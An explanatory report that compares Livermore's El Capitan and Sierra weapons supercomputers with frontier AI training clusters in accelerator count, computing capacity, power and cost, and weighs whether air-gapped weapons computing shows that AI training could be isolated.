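# El Capitan and Sierra compared with frontier AI training clusters in scale and workload

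## What the two kinds of machine are and why they are compared

El Capitan and Sierra are supercomputers that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) acquired to simulate nuclear weapons. Both were installed at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, where weapons calculations run on a classified network with no link to the internet. Sierra entered service in 2018 and no longer runs. Its successor, El Capitan, is the laboratory's current flagship. A frontier AI cluster is one of the largest installations of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. The comparison comes from AI security, because AI companies hold models worth stealing and the weapons computers are working examples of very large machines with no outside connection.

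Security specialists call this kind of isolation an air gap, meaning that a computer system has no network connection to the outside. An air gap can enclose a whole network of computers that can exchange data with one another. Livermore's weapons computers sit on a shared classified network, and the laboratory is also the primary data center for the Enterprise Secure Network hub, a classified computing environment that LLNL set up to speed collaboration across the weapons complex (LLNL 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that classified nuclear weapons systems are not immune to cyberattacks, even though they are on air-gapped, closed networks.

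### Simulation in place of nuclear tests

AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, describes the NNSA as a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. Its job is to keep the country's nuclear warheads safe, secure and effective, and it oversees three weapons laboratories: Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Those laboratories could check a design by exploding a device underground until 1992, when the United States stopped testing but kept the warheads in service.

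Computer simulation was already an old tool by then, but it depended on the tests, according to *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, a history by McCoy, Clouse and Neely, three people who have run Livermore's weapons computing. When a simulation disagreed with a test, designers adjusted the program until the two matched. They could then put some trust in its results for devices of similar design under similar conditions. After 1992 there were no new tests to calibrate against, and the weapons became less like the ones that had been tested. Designers had expected to replace each type about every 25 years, but the laboratories now had to keep them working far longer, with aging materials and in changed threat environments.

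Simulations therefore had to predict what a device would do from the physics, with fewer adjustable settings, which required far more computing. A simulation of this sort divides the device into small cells and calculates, step by step, how material and energy move between them. Through the 1980s and early 1990s, most weapons simulations were two-dimensional, which in effect treats a device as identical all the way around its axis, but damage from aging isn't symmetric in this way. McCoy and his co-authors put the required problem sizes at thousands to millions of times the state of the art of the early 1990s. Laboratory experiments still supply data on how materials behave, but they reproduce only a small part of the conditions inside a detonating weapon.

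In 1995 the Department of Energy started what is now the Advanced Simulation and Computing program to build the machines and write the software. Its founders aimed to run a first, coarse three-dimensional simulation of a complete system within ten years, on a 100 teraflop/s computer. A teraflop/s is a trillion floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are additions and multiplications of fractional numbers. Livermore's Purple machine met the goal in 2005. Three-dimensional simulation detailed enough for everyday design and assessment took roughly another 15 years.

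A flagship machine is the largest computer in this program at a given time. According to McCoy and colleagues, clusters built from standard commercial parts do most of Livermore's daily design work, including the two-dimensional problems. The flagship runs calculations that would be too large or take too long on other machines, as well as large batches of three-dimensional runs. Livermore installs each new flagship beside the old one and plans to run both for about 18 months so that weapons work does not stop during the change.

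A flagship also starts in unclassified use. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) reported that Sequoia, Sierra's predecessor, had completed its move to classified computing and now belonged exclusively to the simulation program. The unclassified period gives the manufacturer's engineers time to find faults while they can still work on the machine without restrictions. In the 1990s, Livermore moved a computer made by Meiko, a British-owned company, to the secure side before staff discovered serious performance problems in its processors. Most of the Meiko engineers were British citizens, and the laboratory had to escort them on the secure computer floor while they worked. Present security rules also largely forbid returning a classified machine to unclassified use.

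### Sierra

IBM built Sierra, which joined Livermore's machines in 2018 and took second place that year on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It ran in the laboratory's Secure Computing Facility, where, according to LLNL's *Sierra*, scientists used it to assess how nuclear weapon systems perform and to study the underlying physics. It was the first Livermore flagship to get most of its speed from accelerators, chips that carry out the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, whereas an ordinary processor (CPU) is good at long, varied sequences of instructions. Each node, the basic unit of the machine, had two IBM CPUs and four Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), which served as the accelerators. McCoy and colleagues call the choice a major gamble, because Livermore had not yet shown that a large weapons code could run on GPUs. Preparing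 the codes took an estimated quarter of all programming effort over four years. On Sierra, three-dimensional simulations that would have taken weeks on other machines finished in hours or days. Sierra's service ended in the fall of 2025. *LC User Meeting* (Gonsiorowski, 2025), a set of slides for Livermore's users dated October 14, listed the machine as retired and set a November 3 deadline for users to move their data off its file systems.

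### El Capitan

El Capitan is the NNSA's first exascale computer, able to exceed 10^18 operations per second (one exaflop/s). Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it around AMD's MI300A, a package that combines CPU cores, GPU cores and shared memory. AMD calls this package an APU, and each one counts as a single accelerator. Livermore's specification called for at least five times Sierra's performance on a benchmark weapons design code, with a goal of ten times. The laboratory accepted the machine in October 2024 and unveiled it that November. El Capitan did unclassified work for its first months, including, according to LLNL, a prize-winning system for early tsunami warnings. It moved to classified work at the end of March 2025. By that August, weapons designers had used it in the annual assessment of the stockpile, according to NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025). They ran several highly detailed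 three-dimensional simulations and ensembles, which are sets of related runs that help show how uncertain a result is. Regular service, or "production status," began in September 2025, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025), the agency's yearly review of the contractor that operates the laboratory. Unclassified research stayed on Tuolumne, a smaller machine of similar design in the same data center, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025).

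El Capitan led the TOP500 from its unveiling until June 2026, when LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, entered the list in first place. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s to El Capitan's 1.809, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). El Capitan has ranked second since then, and TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten in November.

El Capitan's second place on the TOP500 is weak evidence of how it compares with AI clusters. The ranking uses one test, High-Performance Linpack, in which a machine solves an enormous set of linear equations, and it includes only machines whose owners submit a result. Most owners of the largest AI clusters do not submit one. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud machine with Nvidia H100 GPUs, is an exception in seventh place, but it is far from the largest site run by the big commercial operators.

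### Frontier AI clusters

Private companies own nearly all frontier AI clusters. Some developers, such as Google and Meta, own many of the sites where they train their models. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent much of their computing from cloud companies, which own the buildings and chips. At Livermore, by contrast, the government pays for the machine, a contractor runs it for the government, and the users belong to the weapons program. The accelerators in the AI clusters are mostly Nvidia GPUs, alongside Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

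Pretraining, the first and broadest stage in making a language model, shapes these sites the most. The model begins as a very large set of numbers that hold no useful information. Training software runs the model on an enormous body of text, has it predict what comes next at each point, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. Later stages train it on narrower goals, such as following instructions or solving problems whose answers a program can check. Companies also use the same clusters to run experiments and to answer requests from users of the finished models.

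IT power is the electrical capacity a site has for its computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overheads. Analysts often use it to state the size of an AI site, partly because a building's power supply is easier to observe than the chips inside. Number format is how many bits a computer uses for each number. Physics simulations have traditionally used 64 bits, which hold about 16 significant decimal digits. AI training works with 16 or 8 bits, and some AI work with 4. Most modern accelerators perform many more operations per second in formats with fewer bits, so a FLOP/s figure means little without its number format. El Capitan's Linpack score is not directly comparable with a company's advertised AI speed because the two are measured in different number formats.

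### The argument from precedent

The case for isolating AI training begins with theft and sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on how a government-backed effort to build superhuman AI might protect itself, describes frontier AI research as vulnerable to both, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes so far as to call all the leading US labs almost certainly penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. An air gap would close the most convenient route for stealing a model, which is to copy it out over a network. It would also limit what a model could do to outside computers while still in training. There is separate interest in air gaps for finished models: Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, argue for air-gapped AI systems because models reached through a company's cloud can expose sensitive information. Training a frontier model behind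 an air gap is a much larger undertaking than running one there, and this is where El Capitan and Sierra come in as precedents. The argument has three steps:

1. A very large computer has run for years cut off from outside networks.
2. A frontier AI cluster is a very large computer.
3. Therefore, frontier AI training can run cut off from outside networks.

The evidence for the opening premise goes back further than El Capitan. Sierra ran earlier in the same secure facility, and Sequoia was doing classified work by 2013. Livermore's weapons computers had their own protected network well before any of these machines existed.

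The conclusion is only that a company could isolate its training clusters. Someone could accept this and still think that isolation would cost too much or slow the company down too much. A cluster that answers questions from the public needs some connection to the public, so a company that isolated its training would have to serve customers from other machines or from a part of the site that isn't isolated.

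Reasoning from one case to another works only if the two are alike in whatever made the known case succeed. El Capitan and an AI site that draws about a gigawatt are both very large computers, but that category has no upper size limit, and the two may differ too much in scale for the comparison to hold. An isolated site has to let in and check every additional building, supplier, technician and replacement part. The procedures Livermore can manage for one machine in one data center might extend to a much bigger site with more staff and money, or they might stop working at some size.

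The argument's other weak point is that Livermore isolated computers that simulate physics, and the argument extends that result to computers that train AI models. How hard a machine is to isolate depends on what has to cross the boundary while it works: input data, users' software changes, and the results they take away. A weapons simulation and a pretraining run could differ in all of these even on identical hardware.

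## Number of accelerators and total computing capacity

Sierra had 4,320 nodes with four Nvidia V100 GPUs each, or 17,280 GPUs in total. El Capitan had 44,544 AMD MI300A accelerators at its debut, also four per node. The three AI sites with the most computing capacity at the end of 2026 each have between about 400,000 and a little over a million accelerators.

### Counts at each site

Published sources give El Capitan 11,136, 11,264 or 11,520 nodes. At four accelerators per node, the lowest count matches the 44,544 accelerators of El Capitan's debut. A full cabinet of this Hewlett Packard Enterprise design holds 128 nodes, so the three counts equal exactly 87, 88 and 90 cabinets. Most likely, Livermore added cabinets after the debut, or some counts include cabinets that others leave out. The highest count is only about 3% above the lowest, which is too little to affect a comparison with AI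 sites.

AI companies rarely publish such figures for a single site. Most of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch counts a group of buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator and stand near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, even if they are not networked together. The comparison is therefore between whole campuses and El Capitan, a single machine on one internal network.

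Stargate Abilene, the Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, has eight buildings of equal capacity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs in the first building. Epoch AI's change log, *AI data centers updates*, lists 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips at the site since November 1, 2026. The site's remaining capacity corresponds to about 100,800 of the slightly older B200 chips, for a total of roughly 403,000.

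In a filing with the US securities regulator, SpaceX described a cluster of about 110,000 B200-generation processors at Colossus 2, its site in Memphis, Tennessee, another of 110,000 from the B300 generation, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. In Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, analysts matched these stages to the cooling equipment and gas turbines visible from above, and judged that all 440,000 were in place by mid-June 2026. Epoch has since raised its estimate of the site's capacity by a third. According to Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, the new estimate is based on images from October 28, when Epoch counted three buildings in operation. If the added processors are as fast as the earlier ones, the site now has about 580,000.

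New Carlisle, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, has the most chips, but its count is the least certain. Amazon's cloud chief said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of the company's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* assigns that figure to the first seven buildings. Nine more buildings had opened by March 2026. Scaling up from the first seven gives a little over a million Trainium2 chips in those sixteen. Epoch estimates that two more buildings opened in October. These have noticeably more computing capacity per megawatt than the rest, close to what Epoch expects from Amazon's next chip, Trainium3, so they may hold that chip instead.

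A figure of one million Trainium2 chips was already being cited in 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Amazon had spread these chips across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Announced totals for AI projects often cover several locations, so dividing El Capitan's count by such a total would understate how El Capitan compares with any single site.

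### Conversion to H100-equivalents

New Carlisle has the most chips of the three AI sites but the least computing capacity, because a Trainium2 does less work per second than an Nvidia H100, while a B200 or B300 does far more than an H100. Epoch counted the first 500,000 or so Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle as equivalent to 300,000 H100s, or about 0.6 H100s each. It counts each chip at Colossus 2 and Abilene as about 2.5 H100s. On those figures, one B300 has the capacity of roughly four Trainium2s.

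The usual remedy is to state every machine's capacity as a number of H100s:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak dense 16-bit FLOP/s per chip ÷ 989 teraflop/s

The last number is the H100's peak speed. "Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication. Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" speed, which applies only when a fixed share of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The sparse speed is often twice the dense speed, so mixing the two would distort the comparison.

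AMD rates the MI300A at about 981 teraflop/s on this measure, almost the same as the H100's 989. El Capitan's 44,544 MI300As are therefore equivalent to about 44,000 H100s (44,544 × 981 ÷ 989). Nvidia rates the V100 at 125 teraflop/s, so Sierra's 17,280 V100s are equivalent to about 2,200 H100s (17,280 × 125 ÷ 989). El Capitan has fewer than three times as many accelerators as Sierra but about twenty times the capacity.

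An independent estimate gives the same result for El Capitan. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts its 16-bit performance at 22% of that of Colossus, the older Memphis site, which was then the largest known AI machine. Colossus had 200,000 chips, a mix of H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed, so El Capitan's performance is equivalent to that of 44,000 of these chips.

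Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speeds. Using 16-bit speeds instead hardly changes the figures for most of these machines, because the H100, B200, B300 and MI300A all run twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. Sierra is the exception because its V100s have no faster 8-bit mode for this kind of work. Dividing their best speed by the H100's 8-bit speed would halve Sierra's figure to about 1,100. The table uses 16-bit figures for Sierra and El Capitan and Epoch's latest estimates for the AI sites.

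| Machine or site | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 17,280 V100 | 2,200 | 0.15% |
| El Capitan | 44,544 MI300A | 44,000 | 3% |
| New Carlisle | a little over 1 million Trainium2, plus two newer buildings | 818,000 | 55% |
| Stargate Abilene | about 403,000 B200 and B300 | 1,019,000 | 69% |
| Colossus 2 | about 580,000 B200 and B300 | 1,475,000 | 100% |

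El Capitan has about a thirtieth the computing capacity of the largest AI site and roughly a third that of one building at Abilene.

Epoch AI's figures are estimates and could be substantially off. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* reports that about 80% of Epoch's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and Epoch's computing estimates often rest on the same evidence. No plausible error of this kind would bring El Capitan close to Colossus 2. If Colossus 2's capacity were smaller by a factor of 1.4, El Capitan would have a little over 4% of that capacity instead of 3%.

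The conversion uses peak figures, which assume that every arithmetic unit is always busy, something no real program achieves, and ignore memory and the network between chips. It also leaves out the 64-bit arithmetic used in physics simulation, where El Capitan compares far better. Someone who has to isolate a site may care more about the number of chips than their capacity, since technicians have to bring in, test and replace them. Colossus 2 has about 13 times as many chips as El Capitan, a smaller ratio than for capacity because each of its chips does more work. New Carlisle has well over 20 times as many as El Capitan.

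### Why the TOP500 misses most AI clusters

The TOP500 is useful for comparing government machines, but AI companies have little reason to submit results. A company would have to take a large part of a cluster away from paying work and tune it for Linpack, a benchmark unlike its own workloads. Publishing the score would also reveal to competitors how much computing the company has. Government laboratories do have a reason to submit, because a high rank shows the public and the legislature what they paid for.

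Microsoft entered its Eagle machine in the TOP500, but its Fairwater site in Atlanta, with an estimated 769,000 H100-equivalents, does not appear in the top ten. Even less is publicly known about Google's machines. Pilz and colleagues note that the company hardly publicizes where it deploys its TPUs.

Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset to fill that gap. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus, with chips suited to large-scale AI training, that had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it began operating. They searched company announcements, existing lists (including TOP500 entries with many GPUs) and records of notable AI models. For each candidate, they looked up the number and type of chips, the owner, the location and the starting date. They found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and another 225 from earlier years. To measure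 growth, they fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they began operating.

By its own estimate, the dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the capacity that fits its definition. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it is expected to cover government machines much more reliably than company ones. That bias makes totals and market shares unreliable. But because the missing machines are mostly corporate, if the dataset shows companies pulling ahead of governments, their real lead is probably larger. Coverage is better for the largest systems, and the dataset includes about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

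Epoch AI's tracker covered about 15% of the world's delivered AI computing when it launched with 13 large US sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered an estimated 44%, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Much of the computing it leaves out is in smaller facilities, which are harder to find. A site larger than Colossus 2 could in principle be missing, but its power supply and cooling plant would be difficult to hide from satellites.

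### How government machines lost the lead

The leading machine in the Pilz dataset in 2019 was Summit, a US government system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. IBM built both Summit and Sierra with V100 GPUs, but Summit had six per node instead of four, for a total of 27,648.

The paper's footnote on Summit gives the machine's 16-bit performance as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is ten times too high. Multiplying 27,648 chips by 125 teraflop/s gives 3.5 × 10^18. The main text correctly puts Colossus, at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, at over 50 times the performance of Summit, which is six years older. The corrected figure makes the ratio about 58, while the printed figure would make it less than six.

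In 2019, Summit, the leading AI-capable machine, had a capacity of about 3,500 H100-equivalents, and Sierra, a classified weapons computer, had five-eighths of that. Scale would therefore not have been an objection to citing Sierra at the time as proof that the largest AI training could run in isolation.

Companies then began to build systems specifically for AI. Pilz and colleagues trace the change to the early 2020s, when models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 led to commercial products and investment followed. Between 2019 and March 2025, the computing capacity of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while that of the leading government and university systems grew 1.9-fold. The difference is statistically significant, and at those rates the ratio between the two groups grows by about 40% a year. Companies' share of the capacity in the dataset rose from under 40% to about 80%. Across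 all leading systems, capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, about half of it from more chips and half from faster ones.

In March 2025, El Capitan was the largest publicly owned machine in the dataset, but it had less than a quarter of Colossus's computing capacity.

Growth at the very top has since been faster. Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. This rate is not strictly comparable with the 2.5-fold rate from Pilz and colleagues, because they tracked the top ten over six years and Cottier tracked only the record holder over less than two. The underlying Epoch AI data begin with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus reached 200,000 in February 2025. New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio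 then held the record in turn until Colossus 2 passed a million in mid-2026.

The trend seems to have held after Cottier's analysis. Doubling every seven months from 200,000 accelerators in February 2025 would give about 1.5 million in late October 2026, and Epoch estimates 1.475 million for Colossus 2 at that date. El Capitan has stayed about the same size, so its share of the record fell from 22% to 3% in about twenty months.

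El Capitan's share of the record capacity will probably keep falling. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote on December 6 that Colossus 2 would be about double its current size within roughly 30 days. Winer points out that Musk named neither a date nor the buildings involved, so the doubling is still a goal. In the summer, Epoch projected that Meta's Hyperion site would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. El Capitan would then have 1.2% of the record capacity. Such projections change considerably. On October 30, Epoch cut its forecast for another site, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from about 3.7 million to 2.3 million.

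### Whole sites and single training runs

The largest site may still be too high a standard for El Capitan, because the argument from precedent concerns training and companies rarely devote a whole site to one training run. Epoch AI cautions that a facility can run many jobs in parallel or divide its chips among users, and several companies share Colossus 2.

Pilz and colleagues estimated the performance that the largest known training runs required by dividing each run's total arithmetic by its duration and assuming that the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company machines consistently had about ten times that performance. El Capitan, with 22% of Colossus's performance, would therefore have had about twice the capacity needed for the largest run of early 2025, provided that training software could use its chips as efficiently as it uses Nvidia's.

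That is no longer true if the tenfold margin still holds. A tenth of Colossus 2 is about 150,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times El Capitan. The true requirement could be higher, because the capacity needed for the largest runs grew slightly faster than the machines did (3.4-fold a year against 3.0-fold), although the difference was not statistically significant. A company that wanted to isolate only its largest training run might therefore need a machine a few times the size of El Capitan, while isolating all of Colossus 2 would require one more than thirty times the size. The smaller figure leaves out the experiments researchers run before committing to a final design. Those experiments use the same kind of chips and produce much of what a thief would want, so the company would have good reason to isolate them too.

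## Power draw and cost

El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts (MW) when it runs Linpack. Colossus 2, the largest AI site at the end of November 2026, has an estimated 1,246 MW of IT power, about 42 times as much. That ratio is somewhat too high because it compares one machine's power use during a test with the most that a whole site's hardware could use.

### Four measures of power

A machine's measured draw is the power a meter records while it runs a particular program, and its peak draw is the most it can pull at once. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who keeps public notes on large machines, lists El Capitan at 30 MW during the Linpack benchmark and 34.8 MW at peak. LLNL lists Sierra's peak as approximately 11 MW.

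IT power, the capacity a site has for its computing hardware, is also a maximum. Total facility power adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI calculates this total by multiplying IT power by peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which it sets at 1.2 for operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

Some sites reach a gigawatt only when measured by total facility power rather than IT power. Stargate Abilene has 824 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI estimates the total facility power of each of its eight buildings at 147 MW, or about 1,180 MW in total. Epoch AI also estimates that the sites it tracks use 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance.

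News reports about El Capitan also mix these measures. According to Axios, the machine uses 30 MW from the local grid. That matches the Linpack figure, so it probably excludes cooling. HPCwire (2022) reported that Livermore had raised the building's electrical supply from 45 to 85 MW so that two exascale machines could run there at once.

El Capitan's peak draw is the figure most comparable to an AI site's IT power, since both are the maximum power for computing hardware, excluding cooling. The table divides by each of El Capitan's two power figures to show how much the choice affects the ratio.

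| Machine or site | Power (MW) | Multiple of El Capitan's Linpack draw (30 MW) | Multiple of El Capitan's peak (34.8 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra | 11 (peak) | – | 0.3 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 (IT power) | 27 | 24 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 (IT power) | 35 | 30 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 (IT power) | 42 | 36 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | 2,263 (IT power) | 75 | 65 |

Epoch AI's November 6 ranking put New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved it into first place. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, had 369 MW in July, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026), and most of its planned capacity has not been built yet.

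Colossus 2 has about 36 times El Capitan's power and about 34 times its capacity in H100-equivalents, so the two have similar peak AI performance per megawatt. Sierra was much less efficient by this measure, since El Capitan draws about three times as much power as Sierra did but has twenty times the capacity.

### Energy over a year

A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. At 60 to 80% of capacity, the total would be 5.3 to 7.0 TWh. Epoch puts the average draw of the city of San Diego at about 800 MW, or 7 TWh a year. El Capitan would use 0.26 TWh if it ran Linpack all year.

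Electricity prices vary by place and contract. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, electricity for the gigawatt site would cost about $610 million a year at full load, roughly El Capitan's purchase price. El Capitan's electricity would cost about $18 million a year.

Even that smaller bill influenced the machine's design. Terri Quinn, then Livermore's associate director for high-performance computing, said in 2022 that the laboratory would keep El Capitan under 40 MW because of the operating cost, as HPCwire reported. Oak Ridge had set a power limit on its exascale machine for the same reason. For AI companies, electricity is a small part of a site's cost, and the harder problem is getting enough of it soon enough. The owner of Colossus 2 installed natural gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, which Epoch AI thinks may have been a way to get faster approval.

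### How Epoch estimates a site's power

Epoch infers a site's power mainly in two ways, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes both.

One starts from cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the equipment that removes the heat shows roughly how much power the computers can use. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit in satellite images, then count the units and their fans. A statistical model, which Epoch fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts those features into a capacity for each unit. The calculation is then:

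IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term is there because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

The other way starts from the chips, when Epoch knows how many there are and of what type:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch trusts this calculation more, but the chip count is often secret.

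Colossus 2 shows how the two work together. The SpaceX filing that lists the site's processors also gives the "compute power" of each stage, which Epoch interprets as server power: about 210 MW, 220 MW and over 400 MW. The stages add up to about 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946 MW, the estimate that stood until November. As a check, Epoch's analysts estimated that the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW. An estimate based on the gas turbines gave about 900 MW.

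Estimates do not always agree this closely. According to product specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. But where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. For Abilene, estimates of total facility power per building from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

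Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes larger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings at New Carlisle, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. For these, Epoch relies more on regulatory filings and the efficiency of Amazon's chips.

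Cooling equipment also shows how much computing a building could support, which may be well above what it holds. Livermore's data center has 28,000 tons of cooling (a ton is a unit of heat removal), or about 123 MW at the conversion Epoch uses for cooling towers. An analyst who saw only the cooling plant and assumed it served one machine would estimate El Capitan's power draw at around three times the real figure. The risk of overestimating is probably smaller at AI sites, where owners are short of capacity and fill buildings quickly.

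Epoch's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 in either direction, which covers about 80% of cases. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW. This makes the ranking of the top three sites uncertain but has little effect on the comparison with Livermore, since even 740 MW is 21 times El Capitan's peak.

### What El Capitan and Sierra cost

The $600 million price usually given for El Capitan comes from the Department of Energy's August 2019 announcement of the contract with Cray, *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019). Hewlett Packard Enterprise was buying Cray at the time and later delivered the machine.

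A Cray securities filing quoted by GeekWire describes a fixed-price contract of about $523 million to build El Capitan. That sum also paid for prototypes, several smaller systems that Cray was to deliver along the way, maintenance, and analysts to help the laboratory's users. The remaining $77 million or so of the roughly $600 million total probably went to development work, which the filing lists separately.

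The price was also not completely fixed, because Livermore and Cray agreed to share the risk of memory and storage prices changing before delivery. The adjustment could exceed $100 million. If those prices rose, Livermore could pay more or take a smaller machine. Axios still reported a cost of $600 million when the laboratory dedicated El Capitan in January 2025, but that may repeat the 2019 figure, and the actual cost could be considerably higher or lower.

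Sierra's price is less certain because the Department of Energy bought it together with Summit, Oak Ridge's machine. Physics Today (2015) reported a single $325 million contract with IBM for the two. Sierra's share would be about $163 million if the money were split equally, or about $125 million if it were divided by GPU count, since Summit had more GPUs. Neither estimate includes a further $100 million that the department announced at the same time for five companies to develop supercomputing technology.

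### Cost per megawatt

Epoch estimates the cost of AI sites by multiplying their IT power by a standard rate of $38 million per megawatt. About $26 million of this is for servers and network equipment, and the other $12 million is for the building, land and utility works.

| Machine or site | Cost | Power (MW) | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra (estimated share) | $125–163 million | 11 | $11–15 million |
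| El Capitan | $600 million | 34.8 | $17 million |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | $35.8 billion | 946 | $38 million |
| Colossus 2, planned for early 2027 | $58.0 billion | 1,531 | $38 million |
| New Carlisle | $39.3 billion | 1,037 | $38 million |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, planned for 2028 | $85.7 billion | 2,263 | $38 million |

The AI sites all come out at $38 million because Epoch applies the same rate to each, so the matching figures are not evidence that the sites cost the same. Amazon designs its own chips and may well pay less for hardware than SpaceX, which buys from Nvidia. Epoch defends the single rate by arguing that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, but it acknowledges that individual sites vary a lot. The inputs are also estimates. Epoch takes server costs from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis and building costs from an index by the consultancy Turner & Townsend,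 to which it adds 7 to 10% for liquid cooling.

Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per gigawatt has barely changed since its 2025 announcement, which gave a figure of $44 billion. That figure is still in circulation and can make costs appear to have fallen, because it is per gigawatt of server power, while the present rate is per gigawatt of IT power. A gigawatt of servers needs 1.14 GW of IT power, so the older figure is equivalent to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power ($44 billion divided by 1.14).

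By these figures, an AI site costs more than twice as much per megawatt as El Capitan, but the two prices cover different things. El Capitan's contract covered the computers and their support. It left out the building, which Livermore already had, and the electrical and cooling upgrade, which was a separate project. Epoch's rate includes the computers, the building, and the electrical and cooling systems, but not maintenance or support. Neither price includes electricity, the operator's own staff or software development.

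A fairer comparison is between El Capitan's $17 million per megawatt and the $26 million per megawatt that Epoch allows for servers and network, which makes the AI hardware about 50% more expensive. Some of the difference is probably due to timing, since Livermore agreed its price in 2019, before the boom in AI chips, and some is probably due to Nvidia's profit margin. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), an analysis of AI industry prices, suggests that computing without Nvidia's chips might cost up to 25% less, other things being equal. A 25% cut would reduce the $26 million to about $20 million, not far from El Capitan's figure.

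El Capitan's price was fairly ordinary for its size, perhaps low. At Epoch's full rate, a new AI site with the same peak draw would cost about $1.3 billion, which several technology companies could easily afford. Frontier AI clusters cost far more in total mostly because they draw more power.

### Who pays, and how fast the machines grow

Congress pays for the weapons computers through yearly appropriations. The Advanced Simulation and Computing program received $866 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration asked for $910 million for 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Most of the money goes to other things, such as writing and testing the weapons codes. The budget line for computers and their system software was $259 million in 2026, shared by Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. El Capitan's $600 million cost exceeds two years of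 that funding. A second line, of about $221 million, pays for floor space, electricity, network connections, cybersecurity and user support.

When the parties signed the El Capitan contract, the government had committed only about $5 million, and the rest depended on later appropriations. Livermore could cancel the program at a decision point planned for 2021, or end the contract later for its own convenience. Cray expected acceptance in March 2023, but the laboratory did not accept El Capitan until October 2024, more than five years after signing and about six years after Sierra entered service. In 2022, Livermore expected to use El Capitan until 2030.

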